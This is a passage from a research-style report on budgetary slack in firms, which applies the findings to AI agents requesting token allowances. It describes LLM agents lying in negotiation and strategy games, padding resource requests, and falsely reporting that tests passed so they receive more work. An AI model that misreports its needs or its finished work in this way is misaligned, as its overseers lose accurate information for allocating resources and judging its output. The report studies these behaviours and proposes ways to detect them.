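Models were more truthful than people under both procedures. Unlike people, they were also more truthful under the procedure where lying was never beneficial than under the other, which suggests that they responded to the incentive.

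The agents were far less truthful under the Boston procedure, which makes each acceptance final. An agent that applies first to a popular partner and is rejected may find its second choice already taken, so it can gain by ranking a safer option first. Misreporting often helped agents under this simpler procedure but often hurt them under the more complicated one, the modified version of deferred acceptance, even in markets where the right lie would have helped.

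The failed lies should not reassure an allocator much, because an agent that lies badly still distorts the allocation. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning, so a model that reasons for longer might find successful lies that these agents missed.

The models may also have been truthful partly because their training data covered these procedures. Their reasoning sometimes named a procedure or stated that truth was the best strategy, although the prompts gave neither. Deferred acceptance has been a standard subject in economics for decades. But under top trading cycles, another well-known procedure where lying never helps, Gemini ranked truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time.

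No such literature exists for a new rule such as Audited Pivot Scoring. Researchers could test whether models can follow it unaided by describing the rule to agents, giving them no calculator, and telling only half of them that truthful reporting pays best. If only the informed agents reported honestly, the allocator would have to explain the rule as well as adopt it.

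## Trust and reputation over repeated requests

Most of the experiments so far paired strangers who never knowingly met again. In a firm, a manager and a superior may deal with each other for years, so the manager can use the next budget to reward the superior's generosity or punish a broken promise.

### A generous salary

In Zhang's (2008) *The effects of perceived fairness and communication on honesty and collusion*, a superior set the salaries of two managers. According to Douthit and Stevens, the managers built less slack into their budgets when the superior offered higher pay. But the superior couldn't refuse a budget, and Zhang treated slack as a direct measure of honesty, so the result doesn't separate a reluctance to lie from a wish to return a favour.

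Douthit and Stevens' second experiment better separates them. Superiors again started each round with 100 experimental dollars, but now chose how much of that to pay the manager as salary. The manager learned the salary before seeing the project's cost, and never knew how much the superior had to spend. A superior who cared only about money would pay nothing, expecting the manager to claim all the slack anyway.

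| | Manager proposes a split | Manager states the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| Slack share | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Requests refused | 18% | 23% |
| Superior's average earnings per round | 101 | 113 |

Having to state a cost reduced the slack share by 0.14, and this effect did not vary detectably with salary. Managers were still reluctant to make a false statement when they also had a favour to repay.

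Subordinates took less slack when they were paid higher salaries, but not enough to cover the extra pay. Each extra dollar of salary lowered the slack share by about 0.004. The average project had about 100 dollars of available slack, so a superior who paid another 10 dollars got back roughly 4, and the most profitable salary was zero.

The first experiment, where superiors had to pay the full 100, suggests the same. Superiors who could choose the salary saved about 70 dollars per round. When managers stated costs, the superiors' income from projects fell only from 49 to about 44. However, Douthit and Stevens reused the earlier data for this comparison, so they didn't assign people at random to the two salary arrangements. A higher salary also makes a manager richer, which could reduce padding even if the manager feels no gratitude. Having a computer set some salaries at random would separate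 the effect of gratitude from that of wealth.

Superiors were stricter with requests that stated a cost. The researchers estimate that superiors who refused 20% of proposed splits at a given level of generosity would refuse about 37% of equally generous cost statements. Superiors also refused more readily after paying a higher salary. Refusing a profitable project loses the superior money, so they seem to have been willing to lose money to punish a manager who had lied to them or repaid a favour poorly.

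### Slack as a gift

A superior can also be generous by tolerating slack. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, tested whether managers reciprocate by working harder. In each round, a manager announced a production target and privately chose high or low effort. Output was either 4 or 10 units. High effort raised the chance of 10 units from one third to two thirds, but it cost the manager 20 cents instead of 5.

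The manager earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above the target. The superior earned 20 cents per unit, minus the manager's pay. For half of the 96 business students, the superior could refuse the target, in which case both players earned 50 cents.

Students played both roles over at least 40 rounds, so they knew what output to expect from a manager and could easily recognise a padded target. Low effort was much harder to detect, because bad luck could lead to the same output. If everyone cared only about money and superiors could refuse, managers would choose low effort and a target of 4, the lowest that superiors would accept, which would make the slack share one third.

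Superiors who could refuse tolerated an average slack share of 0.39. Managers chose high effort 36% of the time, even though this always lowered their expected pay. Superiors' expected pay was 58.8 cents, above the predicted 50, and managers' was almost exactly the predicted 65.

The exchange was stronger when the same two people stayed together:

| Superior can refuse | New partner each round | Same partner for at least ten rounds |
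|---|---|---|
| Slack share | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Managers choosing high effort | 30% | 42% |
| Manager's expected pay (cents) | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Superior's expected pay (cents) | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Superiors did no worse with a lasting partner than with rotating ones, although a superior who looked only at slack would prefer rotating partners. Managers kept most of the benefit of the longer relationship.

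Gratitude may not explain all of the extra effort, because an easy target also reduces what the manager loses by working hard. High effort costs the manager 15 cents. When the target is 4 or less, it raises the average bonus by 10 cents, so the net loss is 5 cents. When the target is 10, the manager can't earn a bonus and loses the full 15 cents. But since high effort loses the manager money at every target, some motive other than money must have contributed.

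When superiors couldn't refuse, the slack share also rose with experience, from 0.82 the first time students played the manager to 0.91 the second time, while their effort hardly changed. Schatzberg and Stevens suggest that students who had seen padded targets while playing the superior came to treat padding as normal.

This could explain a conflict with Stevens's 2002 study of reputation and ethics. In that study, people with stronger ethical concerns built in less slack, whereas in the later experiment ethical concerns predicted effort but not slack. Participants in 2002 dealt with the experimenter and couldn't see each other's budgets, so they couldn't learn that everyone padded. Douthit and Stevens also cite the 2002 study as evidence that reputation affects slack. Repeated dealings may therefore reduce slack by giving managers a reputation to protect, but also increase it by showing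 them how much other people get away with.

### Promising a say and then overruling

Managers may react badly if a superior asks for their view of the budget and then ignores it. In *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013) describe the manager's expectation of influence as a psychological contract, which is a belief that the other side has made a promise, stated or unstated.

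They had 82 business students act as managers. Each round, a student privately saw a production cost between 2 and 8 dollars and requested a budget. The superior was a program, though the students didn't know this, and it followed one of three rules:

- Full influence: the superior approved every request within the possible range, as in a trust contract.
- Some influence: the superior cut every request by a random amount between 0.80 and 1.20 dollars.
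- No influence: the superior approved 5 dollars whatever the student requested.

Production went ahead only if the approved budget covered the cost, and the student could keep what was left. After five rounds, the researchers announced a personnel change and gave each student a new superior with a different rule.

| First superior | Honesty score | Superior kept promises (1 to 7) | Firm's profit per round (dollars) |
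|---|---|---|---|
| Full influence | 0.77 | 6.1 | 2.21 |
| Some influence | 0.54 | 3.6 | 1.05 |
| No influence | 0.65 | 3.4 | 1.49 |

The profit figures exclude the first round and assume the product sells for 8 dollars. At this level of honesty, the firm earned more by trusting the managers than by setting a fixed budget.

Krishnan and colleagues argue that students who felt cheated retaliated by lying, and did so most when lying also benefited them. The promise these students felt was broken was largely implied. The instructions said that the superior would review their requests, but also that the approved budget might be higher or lower than they requested.

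A simpler explanation for the group with some influence is that most of its padding may have been a defence against having its requests cut. A student whose cost was 5 dollars and who honestly requested 5 received about 4, so production stopped. To be sure of covering the cost, the student had to request 6.20. The usual formula would give that request an honesty score of 0.60, even if the student wanted no slack. The group's actual score was only slightly lower, at 0.54.

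Students with no influence provide a better test of retaliation because their requests did not affect their budgets. They still scored below the group with full influence. But an honest request gained them nothing either, and they had to discover the rule themselves, so some may have padded their requests to see what would happen. The main statistical test combines them with the group whose requests the superior cut (0.58, against 0.76 under full influence), so defensive padding also contributes to that result.

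The researchers also let students secretly donate their slack to charity, in case some wanted to lie to the superior without profiting from it. Students gave away 41% of their slack when they had no influence and 19% when they had full influence. However, students with no influence received slack whenever their cost was below 5 dollars, even if they hadn't asked for it, and they may have donated it because they felt uneasy keeping it.

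In later requests, students who got full influence only after the personnel change were less honest than those who had it from the start, with honesty scores of 0.63 and 0.76 (p < 0.01). They also trusted the superior less, with an average rating of 4.9 against 2.3 on a scale from 1 (complete trust) to 7 (complete distrust). Their new superior had approved everything they asked for, so they seem to have blamed that superior for what the previous one had done.

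Practice could account for some of this. No student had full influence in both halves of the experiment, so everyone in the later group had also played five more rounds. In the Zurich die experiment, people lied more the second time even though no one had broken a promise to them. But Krishnan and colleagues found no significant decline within either five-round half, which makes practice less likely to be the whole explanation.

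### When good results raise the target

Managers also have a reason to hold back if superiors use this year's results to set next year's target, a problem Weitzman saw in the Soviet bonus scheme. Suppose a manager can produce 14 units easily or 20 with hard work, and earns 5 cents for each unit above a target of 14. With a fixed target, hard work earns 30 cents every year. If the target instead rises to match last year's output, producing 20 earns 30 cents in the first year, but after that the manager has to work just as hard to meet the target and earns no bonus.

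Raising output by one unit a year doesn't help, because the bonuses still add up to 30 cents. The manager does best by producing 14 units every year until the last.

This weakens the case for a limit based on past performance, which reduced slack in the 1991 experiment by Chow and colleagues. Such a limit works well if people don't expect it, but people who expect it can lower it by performing worse beforehand.

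An allocator can create the opposite problem with an AI agent by basing each token allowance on what the agent used last time. An agent that finishes a job using few tokens then gets a smaller allowance for the next one, so it would do better to waste tokens. This matters only if the agent's goal or training gives weight to later allowances.

### Forecasts that nobody can enforce

People sometimes pass on useful information even when they have a reason to exaggerate and nobody can hold them to what they say. Özer and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in forecast information sharing*, studied this in a setting where a manufacturer knows more about demand than its supplier. The supplier must decide how much capacity to build before it knows demand. The manufacturer earns more if capacity is high but pays none of the cost.

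Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated the experiment with language models. In their version, demand is 250 units plus the manufacturer's private forecast, which lies between −150 and 150, plus or minus up to 75 units of luck. The manufacturer earns 25 per unit sold. The supplier earns 75 per unit sold but pays 60 for each unit of capacity. With these figures, a supplier who aims for the highest average profit would do as follows:

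| Private forecast and message | Capacity | Manufacturer expects | Supplier expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 100, supplier ignores the message | 159 | 3,975 | 2,385 |
| Forecast 100, supplier believes an honest message | 305 | 7,550 | 4,350 |
| Forecast 0, supplier believes an honest message | 205 | 5,050 | 2,850 |
| Forecast 0, supplier believes a message of 100 | 305 | 6,217 | 350 |

Both sides gain when the supplier believes an honest high forecast. But a manufacturer with an average forecast can gain another 1,167 by exaggerating, which costs the supplier 2,500. Standard theory therefore predicts that messages will carry no information and suppliers will ignore them.

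People did better than that. Manufacturers sent higher messages when their forecasts were higher, and suppliers built more capacity in response. Several research teams later repeated this and other well-known operations experiments and got similar results.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old, in a 30-round game with 40 simulated manufacturers and 40 suppliers. All 11 sent higher messages when the forecast was higher, and all but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, built more capacity when they received a higher message.

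Models differed in how closely their messages followed their forecasts. For each extra unit in the forecast, Llama 3.3 70B raised its message by 0.96, while GPT-4 raised it by only 0.39. A supplier who fully trusted the messages would add one unit of capacity for each extra unit in the message. As suppliers, the six models with reported figures added between 0.20 and 0.63.

These figures measure how closely messages followed forecasts, not how honest the messages were. A manufacturer that always added 50 to its forecast would still raise its message by exactly one unit for each unit the forecast rose, like the biased advisers that sent the truth plus a constant.

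The models were less able to reproduce the variety in people's answers. In another experiment, on ordering stock, people chose a wide range of quantities, while even strong models kept choosing the same few. In the forecast-sharing game, the models' answers differed from people's in both average and spread, and how much each contributed to the mismatch varied between conditions.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible cause in the written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B. When the model cited uncertainty as a reason to repeat its choice, its answers tended to resemble people's less, especially in the forecast-sharing game. People are more likely to change course after a bad round.

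A firm testing a budgeting rule on simulated managers could be misled. The simulated managers might respond to the rule in the right direction, but too few of them might always tell the truth or always claim the maximum. When managers compete for funds, the ones at those extremes can determine who gets the money.

### A record of broken declarations

In the forecast-sharing game, players could judge each other only from the outcomes of earlier rounds. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, gave agents a record of who had kept their word. Twenty agents, all built on GPT-5 mini, managed industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. They drew on a shared natural resource, and all of them lost if it ran out. Before each turn, each agent announced whether it would attack a neighbour and, if so, which one.

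About 44% of the announcements didn't match what the agent then did, even though the prompt hadn't permitted lying. With permission, the figure rose to 65%. In most of the false announcements, the agent either made a threat it didn't carry out or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. It promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate lying, because agents announced their plans a turn in advance and a planned attack could become pointless if the target built up its forces in the meantime.

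In some runs, agents saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of false announcements stayed about the same, but the summary made betrayals, which were already rare, less frequent. Groups also managed their resource better. Without permission to lie, they preserved 54% of it when they had the summary and 40% when they didn't. Across runs with and without permission to lie, the summary reduced the share in which everyone lost from 13% to zero.

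The record may have helped agents decide whom to believe without making the others more truthful. An allocator could also use a record to discount requests from agents that have often been wrong, but it shouldn't assume that the record will stop ordinary exaggeration.

Every agent in Bhandary and colleagues' game was the same model with the same starting resources. A poor record therefore came from different circumstances or random choices, not from an agent being a less honest type than its neighbours. The record reflected an agent's situation in the game more than any lasting trait, which is also a problem for records of real AI agents.

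### An agent that keeps no memory

Managers protect their reputations because they will want money again next year. An agent that starts each job afresh doesn't know how an allocator treated it before, or that its last report turned out to be false. It can respond to its history only if somebody gives it that history, as the researchers did in both experiments with language models.

The allocator should keep this record itself, because an agent that supplies its own history can misreport it as easily as a request. The record also has to contain outcomes, which the allocator won't have for requests it refuses. An agent that is refused because of a bad record could then never improve it, so the allocator might fund a few such requests at random and check the results.

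A record the agent doesn't know about can help the allocator correct the agent's reports, but it can't deter the agent from exaggerating in the current job. To be deterred, the agent must know that its report will affect later requests, and those requests must count toward its goal. In the Confidence Game, the model bluffed least when the prompt drew attention to the next round.

Lack of memory also has an advantage, because a fresh agent can't carry over an old grievance the way the students did when they distrusted a new superior. But an agent could still pad its requests defensively. If it reads a log in which the allocator cut every request by a tenth, it has good reason to ask for about 11% more than it needs. Training could have the same effect without a log, because agents that happened to ask for more would finish more of their tasks and earn more reward.

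Researchers could test whether anything like distrust remains by showing two groups of agents different logs before the same request. In one log, the allocator funded every request in full, and in the other, it cut them all. The researchers would then tell both groups that a new allocator would fund the current request in full. An agent that pads only to defend itself against cuts should stop. If agents shown the log of cuts still asked for more, they would be behaving like the students after the personnel change, though they might just be copying the requests in the log.

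No experiment described here paired a model with a generous allocator, so they don't show whether models reciprocate generosity. Even among people, higher salaries cost superiors more than they saved through reduced slack. An allocator would need better evidence before offering an agent more than it needs in the hope of more honest reports.

### Copies and new versions

Many copies of a model may work for the same allocator at once, so the allocator can learn more about the model in a day than a superior learns about a manager in a career. If copies report an 85% chance of success and the report is accurate, the success rate over ten jobs will typically differ from 85% by about 11 percentage points through chance alone. Over 1,000 jobs, the typical difference is about 1 point.

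But when copies of an agent share a record, each can have less incentive to protect it. Suppose a false report gains one copy 1 point now but lowers the value of future requests by 50 points in total, spread evenly over 1,000 copies. That copy loses only 0.05 points on its own requests, so it has reason to lie unless it also counts the other copies' losses.

The agent's goal determines which of these applies. A company that runs every copy for its own benefit could instruct the copies to protect their common record. Copies working for different users have less reason to protect it, because each user gains from their own copy's lie while the other users share the loss.

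A single record for a model can also hide differences between its uses. In the Confidence Game, for example, how often the model bluffed depended heavily on the prompt. Separate records for each combination of model, operator's instructions and type of task would be more useful, although each would contain fewer jobs.

When a developer replaces the model, the allocator has to decide how much of the old model's record still applies. If it transfers the whole record, the new version gets credit it hasn't earned. If it deletes the record, a developer can escape a bad reputation by releasing a new version, and an agent due for replacement no longer has a reputation-based reason to report honestly.

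A compromise is to treat the old record as a small amount of evidence about the new version. Suppose the old version succeeded on 85% of its jobs, and the allocator counts that record as 20 jobs. If the new version then succeeds on 12 of its first 20, the combined estimate is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. If it keeps succeeding 60% of the time, the estimate falls to about 62% after 200 jobs, by which point the old record hardly affects it.

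The developer and the operator usually outlast any version of the model, so they are the closest equivalent to a manager who expects to request a budget again next year. If the allocator ties part of an agent's reputation to them, they have a lasting reason to keep the agent's reports accurate.

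## Slack in real organisations and deployed agents

Laboratory findings on budgetary slack may not hold in firms, where much more is at stake. Participants in an experiment give up a few dollars when they tell the truth, whereas a manager who asks for too little may lose staff, a bonus or even a job, and has to work within the budget for a year. This difference is hard to test because field researchers seldom know the true cost, so most have to ask managers whether they pad their budgets.

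Much of the evidence still comes from experiments. Leading accounting journals published nine studies mainly about slack in private firms between 2003 and 2023, and seven of them were experiments. Most of the field studies described here are older.

### What managers admit

In 1973, Onsi reported that 80% of the middle managers he studied said they bargained for slack. Top managers said they had at least a rough idea of how much slack their budgets contained. Schatzberg and Stevens cite these answers as evidence that padding can be fairly visible inside a firm, so they made it easy to recognise in their own experiment.

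Prendergast (1999), in *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, surveyed all 91 unit managers in four companies in the west of Ireland and received 74 usable answers. There was 84% agreement with statements implying that colleagues padded their budgets, but managers admitted to much less padding in their own.

| Company | Managers who answered | Those whose answers implied slack in their own budget | Average rating of slack in the company (1 to 6) |
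|---|---|---|---|
| North American telecoms firm | 26 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Irish public utility | 18 | 6 | 2.9 |
| North American software firm | 15 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Irish agribusiness | 15 | 2 | 2.5 |

Of the 74 managers, 19, or about a quarter, gave answers that implied slack in their own budgets. Prendergast suspects they were less honest about themselves than about their colleagues. That is likely, but both figures could also be true. If a quarter of managers pad their budgets and each manager knows the budgets of ten colleagues, about 94% of managers will know at least one colleague who pads.

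Neither figure measures how much money was involved. The average slack rating was below the midpoint of 3.5 in every company, so padding may have been common but modest.

Interviews revealed slack that hadn't shown up in the questionnaire. One manager at the utility insisted that he didn't put in slack, then admitted that he dropped projects at the end of the year if they would take him over budget. He may have priced each project accurately, but he could always meet the budget by doing fewer. Prendergast concluded that the utility had much more slack than its managers' ratings suggested.

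### Superiors who know the costs

The interviews fit the laboratory finding that managers usually pad less when the superior has a good idea of the cost. The agribusiness had the lowest slack rating, even though its top managers emphasised the budget more than those of any other company in the study. Its managers said the finance department understood their budgets completely. At the software firm, managers knew their superiors could compare their costs with outside suppliers' prices.

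Appearances also mattered. A manager at the software firm said that anyone who came in 20% under budget on costs would now look foolish. Another manager pointed out that a unit that padded its budget and then worked slowly would show up in the productivity figures.

Technical knowledge alone didn't seem to be enough to prevent slack at the utility. Its finance department said it lacked the knowledge to notice slack, but the utility's managers also had little to fear from going over budget. Prendergast argues that a finance department needs both an understanding of costs and the visible support of top management. With both, the company may not need heavy penalties, because managers expect others to notice any padding.

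This explanation came from the interviews, and the survey didn't test it. Prendergast did test managers' influence on the budget, the company's emphasis on it and each unit's dependence on other units, but together these factors explained only 3% of the variation in slack. Three of the four companies were also in financial decline and paying unusual attention to costs.

### Giving managers a say

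Field studies disagree about whether managers pad their budgets more when they help to set them. Onsi found less slack where managers had more say, but Collins could not reproduce the result in 1978. Merchant (1985) also found less slack in some circumstances, while Lukka (1988) found that having a say in the budget gave managers an opportunity to pad it. Prendergast's survey found a correlation of almost exactly zero between slack and having a say.

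One reason for the conflict may be that budget discussions also inform the superior. Managers at the software firm believed that their superiors used budget meetings to learn where to make cuts. If managers reveal information in these meetings that their superiors could not otherwise get, participation may leave less room for padding. Govindarajan (1986) found that participation reduced slack only where tasks were highly uncertain, which is where a superior has most to learn from the manager.

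Laboratory experiments largely remove this effect because the manager sends one number and the superior can't ask about it. An experiment that let the superior question the manager about the parts of the estimate would be closer to what happens in a firm.

### What tight control displaces

Budget controls that reduce slack may also make managers focus more on the short term. Van der Stede (2000), in *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, surveyed 153 general managers of business units. Units under rigid budget control, where superiors judge managers mainly on whether they meet the budget, had less slack, but their managers focused more on matters that affect short-term results.

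A manager with no padding left can still meet the budget by postponing maintenance or training. A budget experiment would usually miss this, because the project ends once the players have divided the money.

The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that tight control caused either result. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), Van der Stede sent the questionnaire to managers in Belgium, who rated their own slack and short-term focus. A manager under rigid control has more to lose by admitting slack, even in a survey. The model explained about 25% of the variation in slack but less than 7% in managers' time horizons, so the displacement was probably a small part of what made them short-sighted.

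More profitable units had looser controls and more slack. So did units that competed by offering something distinctive rather than keeping costs low, though their slack seems to have come from the looser controls. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, reports results for 153 business units in 37 firms, apparently from the same survey. Tight controls and strong incentives were associated with less slack, and diversification with more. But diversified firms did not rely more on controls to limit slack. They may have accepted some because checking many different businesses would have taken too much of top management's time.

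Other firms seem to tolerate slack on purpose. Schatzberg and Stevens cite a 1989 study by Merchant in which corporations let profit centre managers keep slack as a reward for superior performance. Schatzberg and Stevens saw a similar exchange in their own experiment, where superiors who accepted easy targets tended to get more effort in return.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Van der Stede compares the problem to whack-a-mole and gives Toshiba as an extreme example. Its chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the company had inflated its profits, and reports blamed years of pressure to meet aggressive short-term targets. Van der Stede also mentions weak governance and a deferential culture, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

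Despite this, few firms have given up budgets. In a survey of North American practice that Libby and Lindsay published in 2010, 80% of respondents used budgets for control, and 94% of those had no intention of abandoning them. But they warn that treating the budget as a fixed performance contract encourages gaming.

### What field researchers can measure

Questionnaires often measure budgetary slack by how far managers agree with statements such as "Budgets set for my area of responsibility are safely attainable". Their answers show how comfortable a budget is, but slack depends on what the manager knew when asking for it. An efficient manager may find a budget easy to meet without having misstated anything, and a manager who padded a budget by 10% before prices rose by 15% will say it is tight.

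Accounting records have a similar weakness. Suppose a unit asks for 150 and spends 150. It may have needed the full amount, or needed only 120 and used up the rest. If it spends only 120, the manager may have padded the request, found an unexpected saving or put off some of the work.

The dissertation *An examination of budget slack within an expectancy theory framework* compared a subjective measure of slack with an indicator from published financial statements. The two had a moderately positive relationship that was not statistically significant. At least one of them is probably a poor measure of slack, though two good measures could also give this result if the sample were small enough.

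A firm could instead cut the budgets of some randomly chosen units and see whether their output fell. If Van der Stede is right about short-term thinking, the firm would have to follow them for several years before concluding that it had removed only slack, because some units would keep up this year's output by neglecting next year's.

### A reserve that managers don't regard as a lie

Managers may also disagree with researchers about what counts as misreporting. *The Situational and Control Determinants of Business Units' Slack* (2015) describes a study by Elmassri and Harris of an Egyptian petroleum company, where managers saw slack as a way to manage risk, not as cheating their superiors. At the telecoms firm in Prendergast's study, where top management insisted that every plant meet its cost budget whatever happened, managers called some slack "essential".

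Suppose a job will cost 100 in nine years out of ten and 140 in the tenth. A manager who may never overspend has to request 140 every year, even though the average cost is only 104. If units can't draw on each other's leftover money, each has to hold its own reserve, so ten such units would request 1,400 in total and need 1,040 on average.

A manager who considers 140 the responsible figure isn't knowingly stating a false cost, so a dislike of lying won't lower the request. Even if no one became more honest, the firm could reduce the reserves managers build into their requests by keeping a shared reserve and letting units overspend for good reasons.

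### When superiors cut every request

Superiors who expect padding often remove some of it before they approve a budget. If they cut every request by the same proportion, a manager who asks for exactly what the work requires will receive too little. With a cut of 20%, a manager who needs 100 has to request 125:

request = need ÷ (1 − cut) = 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

| Cut to every request | What an honest request of 100 receives | Request needed to receive 100 |
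|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 111 |
| 20% | 80 | 125 |
| 30% | 70 | 143 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 |

The request for 125 contains 25 of slack under the usual definition, but the manager has none after the cut. An honesty score calculated from requests alone would therefore overstate the firm's loss. If both sides know about the cut, the superior may read 125 as a request for 100, in which case nobody is deceived.

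A uniform cut misallocates money when managers pad their requests by different amounts. Suppose three managers each need 100 and request 100, 125 and 150. After a 20% cut, they receive 80, 100 and 120. The firm spends 300, which is what the three units need, so the problem isn't visible in the total. But the honest manager is 20 short, and the one who padded most has 20 to spare. After a year or two, the honest manager will probably request more.

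Uncertainty about the size of the cut makes the problem worse. If the cut could be anything from 10% to 30%, a manager who must be sure of receiving 100 has to request 143. An average cut of 20% then leaves the manager with 114, so a practice meant to remove slack has created 14 units of it. Krishnan and colleagues put students in much the same position by cutting their requests by random amounts.

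A superior can't fix this just by approving the next round of requests in full, because managers will already have padded them to survive a cut. Announcing the change before managers write their requests would help. The superior could also ask for a best estimate and a separate reserve, but if the superior cut the reserve automatically, managers would soon move it back into the estimate.

Routinely cutting budget requests would work especially badly with AI agents. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied forecast too few tokens, with no sign that they meant to mislead anyone. If an agent needs 100,000 tokens and sincerely forecasts 80,000, a 20% cut leaves it with 64,000. An allocator would do better to compare past forecasts with past use, and might find that it needs to add 25% to the forecast.

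### Coding agents that know their budget

An operator can set a coding agent's budget without asking the agent what it needs. Organisations typically cap the agent's tokens and end the run when it reaches the cap. They have to choose how high to set the cap and whether to tell the agent about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* tests both choices in an experiment with 5,835 runs.

The main test used 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. On each turn, the agent submitted a complete corrected program and learned how many hidden tests the program passed. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Each condition had 544 runs, four per program.

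| Condition | Bugs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the agent about the cap helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length, though it seems to help compared with saying nothing. Compared with the unrelated sentence, stating the budget lowered the repair rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a 6.2-point drop to a 0.7-point rise). Under a tighter cap, it lowered the rate by 4.2 points. Neither updating the agent on its remaining tokens after each turn nor telling it to plan its work made a real difference.

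The unrelated sentence said that the task was one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations, which may have encouraged the model to behave as it would in a test. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they tried only one such sentence in the main test.

The agent also had few ways to economise. It had to write a whole program every turn, in a reply of at most 512 tokens. An agent working on a large codebase can decide which files to read and which tests to run, so knowing its budget might help it more. The main results come from a single open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. A smaller model solved 11% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap, whether or not it knew the budget.

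### What a larger allowance is worth

The agents in this experiment never asked for tokens, but the results show why an agent with a goal might want to pad a request. On a separate set of 18 programs, the agent repaired 63% of the bugs when the cap allowed about one attempt, 71% when it allowed two and 82% when it allowed four. Each figure comes from more than 100 runs but only 18 programs, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

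Bai and colleagues found that success levelled off at higher spending. The caps here were probably too low to reach that point, so an agent told to repair as many bugs as possible would gain from a larger allowance.

In the main test, removing the cap raised repairs from about 291 to 400, but total use rose from 0.34 million tokens to 5.49 million. The additional repairs took about 47,000 tokens each, compared with fewer than 1,200 for each repair under the cap. An agent that counts only completed repairs has reason to use all of those tokens, even if the operator could use them better elsewhere. This is the same conflict of interest that leads managers to pad their budgets.

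The results also give another reason to treat past use as a poor measure of need. Without a cap, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Those runs all failed, and they must have used more than half of all the tokens. An allocator that saw only the average of 10,088 tokens would think a request for 5,000 was modest. Yet with a cap of 1,532, the agent completed nearly three quarters as many repairs as it did without one.

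For some decisions, an allocator may not need the agent's report. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* cites research on routers, programs that choose which model handles each query. One router that worked within a spending limit kept 93% of GPT-4's quality at a quarter of the cost. When a router chooses based on the query and records of past performance, the models gain nothing by exaggerating.

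### When an agent reports on finished work

Agents also report on what they have done. The repair experiment used hidden tests to check whether a program worked, so an agent could not gain anything by claiming that it did. In ordinary use, the operator may have no such tests and may rely on the agent's account to decide whether to pay for more work or give the agent the next job.

A cap can add to the temptation to misreport. The manager at the Irish utility met his budget by dropping projects, and an agent close to its token limit could similarly keep its count down by skipping a check and then describing the job as complete.

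But a false account of finished work is not always an attempt to win resources. Suppose three agents each report that all tests have passed:

- One never ran the tests and assumed that its program was correct. The claim had no basis, but the agent may have believed it.
- Another ran the tests, and its log shows three failures. Nothing depended on its report, because the operator ran the tests again anyway.
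- The last also saw three failures, and the operator gives further work only to agents that report success.

Only the last case closely resembles a padded budget, because the agent had been shown the true result and stood to gain from hiding it. Even then, the agent might have overlooked the failures in a long log. Researchers could check by giving copies of the agent the same log and asking a neutral question about the result. Readers can't distinguish these cases from an incident report that includes the false statement but omits either what the agent had been shown or what it stood to gain.

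The same applies to systems that hand out tasks or computing power based on agents' own reports. To find out whether agents pad their reports in ordinary use, an operator would need to record, for each job, what the agent reported, what it received as a result, and what the job turned out to require.

Slack is in one respect easier to study in agents than in firms, because an operator can run many copies of an agent on the same job with different allowances, while a company can't repeat a year with a smaller budget. Suppose an agent requests 2,000 tokens and its copies succeed equally often with 1,600. The request was larger than the job required. To test whether this was deliberate, the operator could ask other copies for a forecast that doesn't affect their allowance. If they also forecast 2,000, the agent probably misjudged the job, but if they forecast 1,600, the extra 400 looks much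 more like slack.
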